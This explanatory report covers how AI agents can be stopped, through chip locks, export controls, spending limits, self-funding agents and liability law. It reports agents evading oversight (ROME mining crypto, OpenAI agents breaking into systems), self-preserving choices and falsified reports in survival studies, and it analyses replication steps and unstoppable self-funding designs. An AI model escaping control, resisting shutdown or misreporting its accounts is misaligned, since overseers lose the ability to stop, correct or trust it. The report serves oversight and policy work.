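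A saboteur could weaken the lock before the chip leaves the factory. Petrie recommends taking apart a sample of finished chips to check them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews the ways of protecting chips during design and manufacture and finds that none is enough by itself.

Petrie's main goal is to prevent the unauthorised use of more than 10,000 chips, for example by a secret billion-dollar project. An attacker who spent months unlocking ten chips would not defeat that goal, but could still run quite a few agents on them. Ansari argues more generally that the standard should be whether inspectors can detect tampering, as in nuclear inspections, because a determined state could eventually open any chip. But detecting tampering months later does not help against an agent that is working now.

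The larger problem is that today's chips don't have the lock. Ansari says hardware off-switches still need research. He cites an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop such mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to be in use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Older chips will keep running without anyone's permission until their owners retire them, though a firmware update could bring some of them under a weaker version of the scheme.

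#### Who holds the keys

Petrie does not settle who would authorise chips, but suggests national regulators or a group of countries. Whoever held the secret keys would have enormous power. A thief who copied them could issue unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes keeping backups in several places, requiring several independent parties to act together, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

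These chips stop by default, so when governments share the keys, the approval rule determines who can stop them. Ansari describes proposals that would require approval from either all or a majority of a group of governments. If all must approve, any one government can switch off everybody's chips by refusing. If a majority is enough, a single government can't do that, but it also can't stop a dangerous system that the others want to keep running.

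Countries that buy American chips would have good reason to worry about either arrangement. A government with the keys could withhold licences during a trade dispute and shut down another country's hospitals along with its AI companies. Ansari considers this political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical ones. He expects many states would refuse to give anyone such leverage, and nobody has worked out in detail how to divide it. A later report from CNAS (2024) also warns that security mechanisms in chips can be designed well or badly, and cites the module that protects iPhones as an example of good design. That module serves the device's owner by checking that the device runs legitimate software, whereas a licence that a foreign government can withhold does not serve the chip's owner.

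### Export controls and the Chip Security Act

Export controls apply earlier, when advanced chips are sold. The United States has restricted sales to China since October 2022, and it can enforce the restrictions because very few companies make such chips. Ansari cites an assessment that the controls have mostly succeeded, despite smuggling through other countries. The controls limit how much computing a country can do in the coming years, but they can't stop an agent running on a chip that somebody already owns.

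The rules changed repeatedly in 2026. In January the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made it easier to sell some chips to China by replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. The conditions in the Federal Register (2026) require buyers to screen their customers so that unauthorised people can't use the chips remotely. In May the bureau's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) clarified that a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need licences too. The November rule then extended the controls to rented computing.

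Congress is considering whether chips should also report their location. The Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department a year to require that exported chips include a way to detect illegal diversion. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 in March, according to wtfvote.us' bill tracker, *Chip Security Act*. Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) links the bill's momentum to the indictment a week earlier of a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro. Prosecutors accuse the co-founder of diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers.

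One permitted mechanism would measure how long a chip takes to answer a signal from a server at a known place. Signals can't travel faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the answer arrives after five milliseconds, the round trip was at most 1,500 kilometres, so the chip is within 750 kilometres of the server. Ansari cites an estimate that a worldwide network of several dozen such servers would cost less than a million dollars over several years.

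The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, recalls Nvidia's representatives telling him that of course they could track the chips. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account.

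The bill would also allow weaker methods, such as periodic inspections. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the owner can move smuggled chips before the inspectors arrive unless inspections are random or at very short notice.

Lawmakers plan to attach the bill to the defence bill that Congress passes every year. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the chip measures on December 3. According to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026), he was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, and the text of the defence bill could appear within days. Another bill they plan to attach, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Nvidia's powerful Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. As of December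 4, none of these measures was law.

The Chip Security Act requires a way to detect chip diversion, but not a way to switch the chips off. Ansari describes designs that combine location checks with an off-switch, so that a chip stops working if its location can't be verified. These designs are still at the research stage.

### Open-weight models and cheaper computing

The quickest of the four means works only if a provider runs the model. An open-weight model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, are public, so anyone with enough compute can download and run a copy. If the mug seller ran one on a powerful computer in her workshop, neither a model provider nor a hosting company could cut her agent off. She could still switch the computer off herself. If she refused, or if the agent belonged to a criminal, the police would have to find the machine.

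Nobody can recall an open-weight model either. The developer can delete the files from its website, but copies on other people's machines keep working. A government that wanted to stop everyone from using a dangerous open-weight model would have to find every copy, whereas Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 without anyone else's help.

Stopping an agent by withdrawing its computing power gets harder each year because running a model of the same ability takes fewer chips. If a model needs eight accelerators today and better software halves that number each year, it will need only one after three years. Developers can also train a small model to reproduce much of what a larger one does, as Ansari notes. A threshold of 760 chips, or a lock designed to protect 10,000, will then miss more and more capable systems.

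Spreading the work over many machines causes a similar problem. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters on computers on different continents, over ordinary internet connections. Because the work doesn't depend on a single data centre, one company can't end it by closing an account. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, warn that combining AI agents with decentralised systems and cryptocurrency could create "unstoppable autonomous agents". They say that which of these dangers are realistic is an open research question. They also want better evidence on whether decentralised AI can compete with ordinary cloud services on cost, which would matter for an agent that had to pay for its own compute.

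Compute still limits how much agents can do. About 1,200 agents took part in the OpenAI incident, according to Perez, and running that many at once takes far more hardware than running one. Many models also perform better when they use more computation while working on a task. An escaped copy on a single machine would be hard to find, but it would be slower than a large group of agents in a data centre, and it could not easily grow into such a group without renting or taking over more machines.

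### Can agents get compute for themselves?

At least one agent has used computing resources for a purpose its developers never gave it. An agent called ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency (use computers to earn digital money) while a research team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba was training it. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that nobody had prompted it to do so. The activity set off internal security alarms, and the team tightened the agent's restrictions and changed its training.

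ROME diverted compute that its developers had already supplied. Acquiring new machines is harder, and self-replication, in which an agent sets up a working copy of itself somewhere else, is harder still. An agent would have to complete four steps to replicate, which the table compares with what happened at Alibaba and OpenAI.

| Step | What stands in the way | Closest recorded behaviour |
|---|---|---|
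| Get the model's parameters | The provider's security, for a closed model; nothing, for an open-weight one | OpenAI's agents broke into parts of its research systems |
| Get processors | Identity checks, payment, and the security of other people's machines | ROME diverted processors it was already using |
| Start the copy | Limits on network access, and the technical difficulty of setting up a large model | OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission |
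| Keep the copy running | Bills, closed accounts and investigators | OpenAI's agents had a new way to exchange messages within days of losing the old one |

None of these behaviours amounts to replication. OpenAI could stop its agents by halting its own test runs, but that would not have stopped a copy running on someone else's server.

An agent can be good at every step of replication and still usually fail to complete them all. If it had an 80% chance of passing each of the four steps, its chance of completing all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41%. With three independent attempts at each step, its chance of passing each one would rise to 99.2%, and its chance of completing all four to about 97%. A test that allows only one attempt could therefore make replication look much less likely than it would be in practice, where agents can try again.

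Failed attempts can also expose an agent, as the alarms did at Alibaba. Retrying is therefore much riskier for an agent on a monitored system than on an unmonitored one. Once a copy is running elsewhere, it could make further copies under other accounts, and closing one account would not stop the copies on the others.

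## Can an agent be stopped by cutting off its money?

Compute costs money, so whoever controls an agent's money may be able to stop it without shutting down a server. This wouldn't work yet in the mug shop, because the $300 in the payment account pays for stock and refunds, while the owner pays the server and model bills herself. If she emptied the account, the agent would keep running at her expense.

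Cutting off an agent's money stops it only if that money pays for its compute. An ordinary agent's owner pays for its compute, so the owner can always stop it, though slowly, by no longer paying the bills. A self-funding agent is harder to stop this way because it holds money and pays for its own compute without a person approving each payment.

### Limits on spending

Most agents spend their owners' money, and owners can limit the spending in several ways.

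| Control | What it enforces | Who can change or revoke it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prepaid budget | Total spending stays within the amount paid in | The owner, by withdrawing money or adding none | Any bad purchase that the balance covers |
| Cap per payment | No single payment exceeds a set amount | The account holder, through the payment company | Many small payments |
| Signed payment authorisation | Each payment matches terms that a person signed, such as the seller, the highest price and an end date | The signer, if the payment service checks for cancellations | A bad deal within the terms |
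| Approval above a threshold | Large payments wait for a person | The owner | Payments just below the threshold, and approvals that nobody thinks about |
| Reversal | Money comes back after a payment | The bank or card company, usually at the customer's request | Payments that the bank considers authorised, and cryptocurrency |

Owners need to combine spending limits. A cap of $50 per payment still lets an agent empty a $300 account in six payments, so the mug seller also needs a cap on the daily total.

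Signed authorisations suit agents because the terms can be very specific. The mug seller could sign a digital statement that her agent may pay one named supplier up to $50 for mugs until Friday. The payment service would check her signature and the terms before moving any money. This works only if the agent cannot access her signing key.

A spending limit does not prevent foolish purchases. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) gave 12 AI models small budgets of real digital money to buy data from simulated sellers, some of whom tried to overcharge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed all 27 tasks that mainly tested budgeting, but only 7 of the 26 that involved dishonest sellers. In one task with a budget of 2.4 cents, it paid a seller twice for the same document and still spent only 1.3 cents. Claude Opus 5.5 refused the second charge, bought the document elsewhere and spent 2.2 cents,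 so a cap low enough to block Sonnet's double payment would also have blocked Opus's purchases.

Across the 12 models, agents paid a second time in 52 of the 108 cases where a seller asked them to. But three models, Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, made no payment or budget errors in 80 tasks. Chen, Hsieh and Fu recommend checking receipts and listed prices before each payment, which ordinary software can do. Their company sells access to AI models. They ran each task only once per model, with tiny sums, so the exact rates may not hold in a real shop.

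The budgets in this test limited only what the models spent on data. Running the models made up 58% to 99.9% of the total cost of answering research questions. Claude Fable 5.2 used about $2.20 of computing per question and bought less than a cent's worth of data. An owner who caps her agent's purchases therefore needs a separate cap on its use of the model.

Reversal is the weakest of the five controls because it happens only after the money has moved. A bank can often return a fraudulent payment, but it may treat a payment as authorised if the agent made it with the owner's key. Cryptocurrency payments are irreversible, as Allen and colleagues point out, so any limit on them has to take effect before the payment is made.

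### How long the money lasts

Suppose the mug seller now lets the agent pay for its own server and model out of the $300. These cost $30 a day, and the shop brings in $1 a day after stock and refunds. The agent loses $29 a day, so its money runs out in about 10 days (300 ÷ 29). Businesses call this period the runway, and they calculate it by dividing the balance by the daily loss.

| Daily income | Daily loss | Runway from $300 |
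|---|---|---|
| $1 | $29 | 10 days |
| $15 | $15 | 20 days |
| $25 | $5 | 60 days |
| $29 | $1 | 300 days |
| $30 or more | None | No limit |

The runway grows faster as income approaches costs. Raising income from $1 to $15 adds 10 days, while raising it from $25 to $29 adds 240. An owner who watches only the balance might not notice until late that her agent is close to supporting itself. Once income covers costs, refusing new funds no longer stops the agent, and someone has to freeze its account or persuade sellers to refuse its money.

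An agent can also make its money last longer by spending less. If the shop's agent switched to a cheaper model when it had $100 left, and this cut its costs to $5 a day, the first $200 would last 7 days and the remaining $100 would last 25. It would run for about 32 days instead of 10.

A gift can fund an agent just as income can. Hu and Rong (2025), in *Spore in the Wild*, report that the investor Marc Andreessen gave $50,000 in Bitcoin to an AI chatbot called Terminal of Truths, which would cover the mug agent's costs for more than four years. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, a speculative design for agents that carry out dead people's wishes, propose an endowment from which the agent spends only the returns. At 5% a year, an endowment of $219,000 would pay $30 a day indefinitely.

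An agent that runs out of money can start again, so running out does not leave it in a safe state. Hu and Fangting (2026) observe in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, another speculative design, that an agent on a blockchain (a public record of transactions that many computers maintain together) merely freezes when its money is gone. Anyone can revive it by adding more, even decades later.

### What makes an agent self-funding?

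*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system that could keep itself running without people. It would work without real-time oversight, obtain and spend enough resources to sustain itself, move or copy itself so that no single party could easily shut it down, and adapt as conditions changed. Funding itself is only one of these four requirements, which the paper arranges as steps.

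| Level | What the agent can do | What still stops it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Works with accounts and compute that a person supplies | Ending the program or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Self-funding | Earns at least as much as it spends | Closing its server or account, whatever its balance |
| 3. Replicating | Starts new copies and passes on its keys and memory | Closing copies faster than it starts them |
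| 4. Self-sovereign | Also changes its strategies and code to get around obstacles | Nothing that a single company or government controls |

An agent reaches level 2 when its expected revenue over some period at least covers its operating costs. Qu and colleagues write this as E[R] ≥ C, where C includes the model, other tools, the server, transaction fees and failed attempts. Failed attempts can keep an agent from covering its costs. If a job pays $40, each attempt costs $10 and the agent succeeds one time in five, it earns an average of $8 per attempt, $2 less than it spends. It would need to succeed one time in four to break even.

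Agents of this kind usually depend on cryptocurrency. Banks ask customers for identity documents, which an agent doesn't have, whereas anyone can open a cryptocurrency wallet by generating a pair of digital keys. *The Agent Economy* (Xu, 2026) adds that card payments carry a minimum fee of about 30 cents, which makes it impractical to buy a single model reply for a tenth of a cent. Xu wants agents to become economic equals of humans and sees independence from human sponsors as an advantage, but a sponsor is useful to anyone trying to stop an agent. Allen and colleagues also note that cryptocurrency still accounts for only a small share of payments, so such an agent can't pay most sellers.

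### Automaton

Conway Research's *Automaton* is free software for building a self-funding agent. On its first run, the program creates a wallet and takes an initial instruction from its creator. It then looks for work and pays for its servers and models from its balance, which determines one of four levels of activity:

- **Normal.** The agent uses the most capable models and checks often for work.
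- **Low compute.** It switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops tasks it doesn't need.
- **Critical.** It uses its model as little as possible and looks for any source of revenue.
- **Dead.** The balance is zero and the agent stops.

The two middle levels make the agent's money last longer, as in the shop example. The creator keeps some influence, because he or she can add money, read the logs and audit every change the agent makes to its own code. A successful agent is also supposed to start and fund "children" with their own wallets.

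Conway Research advertises this as the first AI that can earn its own existence, but gives no earnings figures. Its companion service, Conway Cloud, rents out servers and access to AI models for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrency tokens that an issuer promises to exchange for ordinary money, usually one dollar each. Buyers don't need an account in a person's name. *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*, an article from the cryptocurrency news outlet Bankless, cautioned when the project appeared that nobody had verified whether it could deliver this at any meaningful scale. Conway Cloud also offers models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so those companies could cut off part of its supply of models.

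### Spore.fun and sealed keys

There is more evidence about Spore.fun, an experiment that began in December 2024. Each agent issued a meme coin, a cryptocurrency token that people buy mainly to speculate, and paid for its servers from the proceeds. If the token's total value reached $500,000, the agent created offspring with slightly different settings. If the token stayed below that value for a set period, such as 14 days, the agent shut itself down.

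Hu and Rong followed the project for several months and interviewed its developers. The agents did issue tokens, fund themselves and reproduce. They produced 13 descendants across the second to fifth generations, but by May 18, 2025, only the original agent was still running. Its wallet held $114,072, enough for ten years at the mug agent's $30 a day if the holdings kept their value. The balance was not earned from work and depended on people's interest in a token.

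The case study of Spore.fun shows that its developers intervened, although Phala, the company behind it, advertises that the agents evolve "without human intervention". The developers kept a kill switch. Fast traders bought up new tokens the moment they appeared and wiped out an early generation, so the developers rewrote the launch procedure to protect later ones.

Unusually, Spore.fun keeps its keys in the trusted execution environment where its agents run. This is a sealed area of a processor that hides programs and data even from the machine's operator. A key that the program creates there never has to leave, so the agent's creator can't read the key or spend the money. Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes an experiment that did the same with a social media password, to prevent the developer from taking back the account. That arrangement was temporary because it included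 a timed release for recovering the credentials, according to *Internalising the Identity Primitive* (2026).

Sealed hardware protects an agent's keys, but the agent still needs electricity to run. *Trustless Autonomy* (2025), a study based on interviews with thirteen people with experience deploying such agents, describes them as unstoppable by design. One interviewee, however, explained that Spore.fun's servers stop running an agent whose token has lost value for two weeks. Another said it was very hard to prove that an agent had shut down for good and would not start again elsewhere. If the machine is switched off and no copy of the key exists outside it, nobody can use the agent's funds to repay the people it harmed.

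### Can agents earn enough?

There is little published evidence on how much agents earn. Qu and colleagues cite a builder who reported that his agent wrote more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week. They also cite a model that, according to its maker, costs about a dollar an hour to run, or about $168 for a week of continuous work. That income would just cover those costs, but the two figures come from different systems, and Qu and colleagues don't give the blogging agent's costs or say whether its income lasted.

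On the Remote Labor Index, a test built from real freelance projects, the best agents in 2025 completed only 2.5% of projects to an acceptable standard. At that rate, a job paying $40 would bring in an average of $1 per attempt. Models have become much more capable and cheaper to run since then, so the old figure is a poor guide to what agents can earn now. Qu and colleagues want tests that measure revenue and costs together. They also point out that an agent doesn't need to be good at everything if it has one profitable niche.

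This makes self-funding agents a realistic prospect, but it doesn't show that any agent has supported itself through ordinary work for long. Spore.fun shows that an agent can survive on money from speculation for some months, so the other ways of stopping one matter.

### Who can still cut off a self-funding agent?

Stablecoin issuers can usually freeze the tokens in a particular wallet, much as a bank freezes an account. Investigators can follow the money because the blockchain makes every payment public. But they first have to identify the agent's wallet, and the agent can open a new one in seconds and move its funds there before the freeze. It could also hold Bitcoin, which has no issuer to freeze it.

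Exchanges, which convert cryptocurrency into ordinary money, can refuse the agent as a customer. This matters if the agent's suppliers accept only bank payments, but some accept cryptocurrency directly. Hu and Long name Venice.ai, which sells the use of open-weight models without requiring an account, and Phala, which sells sealed computing. To cut an agent off, people would have to persuade nearly all sellers to refuse it, because one willing supplier of compute is enough to keep it running.

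The most direct way to stop an agent is still for the company that runs its server to shut it down, as long as the agent hasn't copied itself elsewhere. This works however much money the agent has. It may also be necessary even if the agent's money is frozen, because a freeze has no effect until prepaid services run out. If the agent has paid for its server and model use until the end of the month, a freeze on the 5th could leave it running for more than three weeks.

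Other services can also cut off an agent's income. Spore.fun's agents found buyers for their tokens on the social network X, which limits how often accounts may post and can suspend those it considers inauthentic. One interviewee in *Trustless Autonomy* said most of today's agents collapse when someone cuts off their data feeds or their access to outside software.

The creator may also have kept a share of the money. Qu and colleagues compare agents that have their own wallets with agents that share one with their developer, who can stop them by withdrawing the funds. They expect arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want the profit. With a shared wallet, at least one identifiable person can stop the agent, but that person also profits from keeping it running.

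### Does scarcity make an agent behave well?

Conway Research presents the need to earn money as a form of discipline: "The only path to survival is honest work that others voluntarily pay for." This is partly right, because an agent that nobody finds useful will run out of money, and the cost of compute limits how fast a self-funding agent can grow.

But spam and fraud also bring in money. Qu and colleagues warn that an agent built to maximise revenue may discover that illegal work pays better, even if its creator never intended this. Automaton has a written rule against cheating people, which ranks above the agent's survival. But it also makes an agent look for any source of revenue when its money has almost run out, so whether the agent cheats people largely depends on how well the model follows the rule under pressure. Bankless reported that Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum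 blockchain, objected to the project because such agents lengthen the feedback loop between humans and AI.

Bankruptcy can favour dishonest agents even if no agent cares about surviving. Suppose 100 self-funding agents start work and ten of them cheat their customers. If half of the honest agents but only a tenth of the cheats go bankrupt each month, about 11 honest agents and 7 cheats remain after three months. The share of cheats has risen from 10% to almost 40%, although no agent has changed its behaviour. If the survivors copy themselves, many of the copies will be cheats.

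*Survive at All Costs* (Lu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the threat of shutdown also changes what a model does. The researchers had four models prepare a fictional company's annual reports and warned them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. The scenario also indicated that the models might not be fully monitored. In the two profitable years, every report was accurate. By the third year of losses, 14 of 20 reports showed a false profit, and in 9 of the 20 runs the model had also overwritten the original records. When confronted with evidence, three of the four models denied it.

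That result is worrying for anyone who lets an agent keep its own accounts. But the threat was present in every year, and the comparison is between profitable and loss-making years, so it can't separate an effect of the threat from a tendency to report good news. *PropensityBench* (2025) varies the type and level of pressure, including threatened losses of revenue and cuts to the agent's computing resources, and includes neutral messages for comparison.

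Lu and colleagues also built SurvivalBench, a set of 1,000 scenarios in which an AI system faces a crisis such as bankruptcy or a better competitor. The model chooses between a lawful action that may get it shut down and a harmful one that protects it. Each model gave two answers, one for users to see and one described as a hidden "inner thought" that guides its real actions. The table shows five of the 20 models.

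| Model | Harmful choice in the visible answer | Harmful choice in the "inner thought" | Refused to choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Chat | 0.9% | 92.7% | 0.0% |
| Grok 4 | 2.7% | 68.2% | 17.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.3% | 56.4% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 10.9% | 43.1% | 0.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1.5% | 2.9% | 32.3% |

The high numbers in the middle column are weak evidence of hidden motives. Asking a model for a secret thought that differs from its public one encourages it to invent a villain's thoughts, and Lu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows how to reveal a model's real thoughts. The models date from 2025, and no real money or shutdown was at stake.

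A smaller experiment in the same paper avoids this problem by asking for a single choice. Three small models chose the harmful action in 4% to 8% of scenarios. The researchers then added a few sentences saying the mission mattered most and the model would be useless once shut down. The rate of harmful choices rose from 8.2% to 46.4% for Qwen3-8B and roughly doubled for the other two. Automaton does something similar when it gives the model its balance and survival level at every turn.

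Pressure to survive can also make agents less obedient. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) placed agents in a simple simulated world and told them to fetch treasure. When fetching it put their survival at risk, some avoided the danger instead. Models differed a good deal, and some may have treated the simulation as a game.

An owner can keep the financial limit without putting this pressure on the model. The agent program can track the balance, pause the work when money runs low and ask the owner whether to add more. The program needs to give the model the balance only if the task requires it, and nobody needs to tell the model that it will die when the balance reaches zero.

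## Can the law punish or deter an agent?

Freezing an agent's wallet or closing its server can stop it without anyone deciding who was to blame. Legal punishment requires someone to blame, and under present law that is never the agent, because AI agents are not legal persons. A legal person is an entity, such as a human or a company, that can own property, make contracts and answer for itself in court. If a court fines the mug seller for something her agent did, she pays the fine with her own money.

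The law can still influence agents through people, who will choose, build and supervise an agent more carefully if they have to pay for its mistakes. Some legal scholars also want to penalize the AI itself, but scholars disagree about whether an agent would respond.

### Who pays when an agent causes harm

In the earlier example, the mug seller's agent flooded a potter with orders overnight. Suppose he spent $9,000 on clay and extra help to fill them, and the seller now refuses to take the mugs.

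Agency law, the rules about people who act on behalf of others, is one source of guidance. It does not apply directly to software because, as Kolt notes, the leading American restatement limits principals and agents to individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can hold legal rights and duties. Kolt therefore uses it as an analogy. A principal, such as an employer, is liable for harm that an agent does within the authority the principal gave, or that the principal approves afterwards. The mug seller gave her agent the power to order stock, so a court that reasoned this way might make her pay the potter. She would have a better defence if the agent had broken into his website.

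The restatement also makes principals liable for their own carelessness in selecting, training or supervising an agent, and Kolt suggests a comparable rule for those who design, deploy and supervise AI agents. This is close to ordinary negligence law, under which a victim must show that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused a foreseeable harm. The mug seller was arguably careless if she set no limit on orders, as was the model's provider if it knew that the model tended to repeat orders but told nobody.

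Autonomy causes problems for both approaches. The less control a principal has over an agent, the less likely the principal is to be liable for what the agent does. Kolt quotes the philosopher Matthew Oliver's warning that this would reward people for failing to control their AI. Requiring harm to be foreseeable has a similar effect, because nobody may have to pay for the most surprising harms. Kolt doubts that this requirement suits such unpredictable systems. He would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who has the means to repair it. By that test, the mug seller would be responsible for the missing order limit, and the provider for a fault that affects thousands of shops. A customer who uses a company's ready-made agent can usually neither test nor alter it, so she would seldom be the right person to hold liable.

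Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, mention one decided case. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada liable because its website's chatbot had told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal disagreed and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars. A small-claims ruling doesn't bind other courts, and this chatbot gave information but took no actions. Still, deployers who blame their own software should expect courts to reject the argument.

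Desai and Riedl use agency law as a list of harms to prevent rather than a set of rules to impose on software. An employer relies on incentives and penalties because he can't rebuild an employee, but engineers can limit what an agent does through the interfaces that connect it to other services. They also argue that current alignment work omits loyalty to the principal, one of agency law's main duties, and want developers to add it. They think penalties are a poor way to control an agent but are still useful for controlling the people who run it.

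### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union is about to make it easier to claim against software companies. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 and applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Under it, a manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not at fault. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, says the directive covers AI and other software. The manufacturer also remains responsible after the sale for as long as it controls the product, so it can be liable for failing to supply a security update. This matters for hosted models because a provider can change them at any time. Companies can't use a contract to escape this liability, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

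Few victims could prove what went wrong inside a model, so the directive eases the burden of proof. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence and may presume a defect after an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use. If the technical evidence is still too difficult after disclosure, a victim may need to show only that the product was likely defective, or that the defect likely caused the damage.

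The directive covers injury to people, including psychological injury, as well as damage to their property and loss of their data. It does not cover purely financial losses, or property and data that people use only for business. A family whose agent deleted their photographs might have a claim, but the potter with a shed full of unwanted mugs would not, nor would an owner whose agent overpaid a supplier. The new rules therefore do not cover much of the harm that purchasing agents are likely to do.

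| Basis of the claim | Who usually pays | What the victim must show | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency principles, by analogy | Deployer | The deployer authorised the act or approved it afterwards | Acts beyond the agent's authority |
| Negligence | Whichever of the deployer and provider was careless | Carelessness caused a foreseeable harm | Behaviour that nobody could foresee |
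| EU product liability | Provider or another manufacturer | A defect caused injury, property damage or loss of data | Purely financial losses and business property |

Older products stay under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring them under the new ones. National versions will also differ. By August 2026, nine countries' laws or drafts let a company avoid liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but Finland's draft did not. Developers often can't explain why a model misbehaved, so this defence could decide many AI cases.

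### When does a penalty deter?

Liability deters wrongdoing only if the wrong costs more than it brings in. Suppose a business can gain an amount b by letting its agent post fake reviews of its rivals. If the chance that it will have to pay is p and the penalty is S, the expected penalty is p × S. A business that cares only about money will hold back if

p × S > b, which is the same as S > b ÷ p.

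If the gain is $10,000 and the probability of being penalized, p, is 0.2, the penalty must exceed $50,000. A $10,000 penalty would be far too small, because four times out of five the business would keep the money and pay nothing.

If the business is a company with only $20,000, a court can order it to pay $60,000 but can't collect more than it has. The expected penalty is at most 0.2 × 20,000 = $4,000, so the company comes out $6,000 ahead on average. Even if it still holds the $10,000 gain when the court collects, it can lose only $30,000, so the expected penalty is $6,000, which is still less than the gain. Lawyers call such a defendant "judgment-proof", and ordering it to pay more doesn't change what it expects to lose.

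| Chance of having to pay | Penalty needed to outweigh a $10,000 gain | Is losing $20,000 enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | More than $100,000 | No |
| 0.2 | More than $50,000 | No |
| 0.4 | More than $25,000 | No |
| 0.6 | More than about $16,700 | Yes |

A better chance of catching the wrongdoer can therefore replace a heavier penalty. For the wrongdoer to be caught, a victim has to notice the harm, trace it to the agent's owner and prove the claim. If the chances of these steps are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.5, then p is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.2. If every agent carried proof of its owner's identity, the chance of tracing the harm would rise to 1 and p to 0.4. If good logs also raised the chance of proving the claim to 0.75, p would reach 0.6, and the threat of losing $20,000 would be enough to deter.

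### Minimum capital and insurance

Lawmakers could also require companies to hold more assets before they run an agent. The risk of losing those assets deters a company from seeking a gain of b only if they exceed b ÷ p, which is $50,000 in the example. Compensating the victims may take more. If rivals lost $80,000 in sales to the fake reviews, a company with $50,000 could not fully repay them.

Minimum capital is expensive because the money sits idle in case of a harm that may never happen. The mug seller couldn't afford $50,000. It would make sense to base the minimum on how much damage an agent can do, so that a company whose agent has a small spending cap needs little capital. The law would also have to require owners to keep the money in the company, or they could withdraw it before a judgment.

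Insurance is cheaper because many owners share the risk. A policy could pay the rivals their $80,000, but it also moves the loss from the owner to the insurer, so she has less reason to be careful unless the price depends on what she does. Suppose an agent has a 4% chance each year of causing a $50,000 claim, or 1% if its owner limits its orders. Leaving aside the insurer's own costs, the fair premiums are $2,000 and $500, so the limit saves her $1,500 a year. If the insurer can't tell careful owners from careless ones, the limit doesn't lower her premium. Insurers also usually refuse to cover deliberate wrongdoing, so insurance suits accidents such as the flood of orders better than it suits fake reviews.

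Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, propose that insurers set premiums according to how "agentic" a system is, meaning how rigidly it keeps to its preferences, how much it does without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal. Insurers would measure these traits with probes, tools that read a model's internal activity, which would be harder for a model to fake than good behaviour. Regulators would require minimum cover. Boddy and Joseph cite car insurers' push for airbags as evidence that insurance can make an industry safer.

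Their measurements still need testing across different fields and kinds of agent. An insurer would also want a record of claims showing that persistent agents cost more than hesitant ones. Until then, it could base its prices on simpler facts, such as an agent's spending limits and past accidents.

### Whose agent was it, and which one?

None of this helps if the victim can't find anyone to sue. In 2026, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who maintains the programming library matplotlib, and he didn't know whose agent it was.

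*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) gives an imaginary example with many more suspects. A man lets his AI assistant speed up his home internet. It starts seventeen copies of itself, consults another company's models and sends out a group of cheap open-weight agents. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his home has been using a defence contractor's network without permission. The open-weight agents no longer exist, and the other systems all report that they stayed within his instructions.

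Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" from "thick" identity. Thin identity means connecting each action to a responsible human, which is enough to sue an owner. Thick identity means sorting AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that a penalty falls on the unit that did wrong. Thick identity is necessary only if the law is meant to influence the AI directly.

One argument for punishing or deterring agents themselves is that they resemble employees. If a shop worker attacks a customer, the law can punish the worker and, in some cases, the employer. The worker knew of the plan and could have prevented the attack by not carrying it out. An agent's owner, like the employer, often can't predict what the agent will do or afford to check every decision. The owner may also be dead, bankrupt or in another country.

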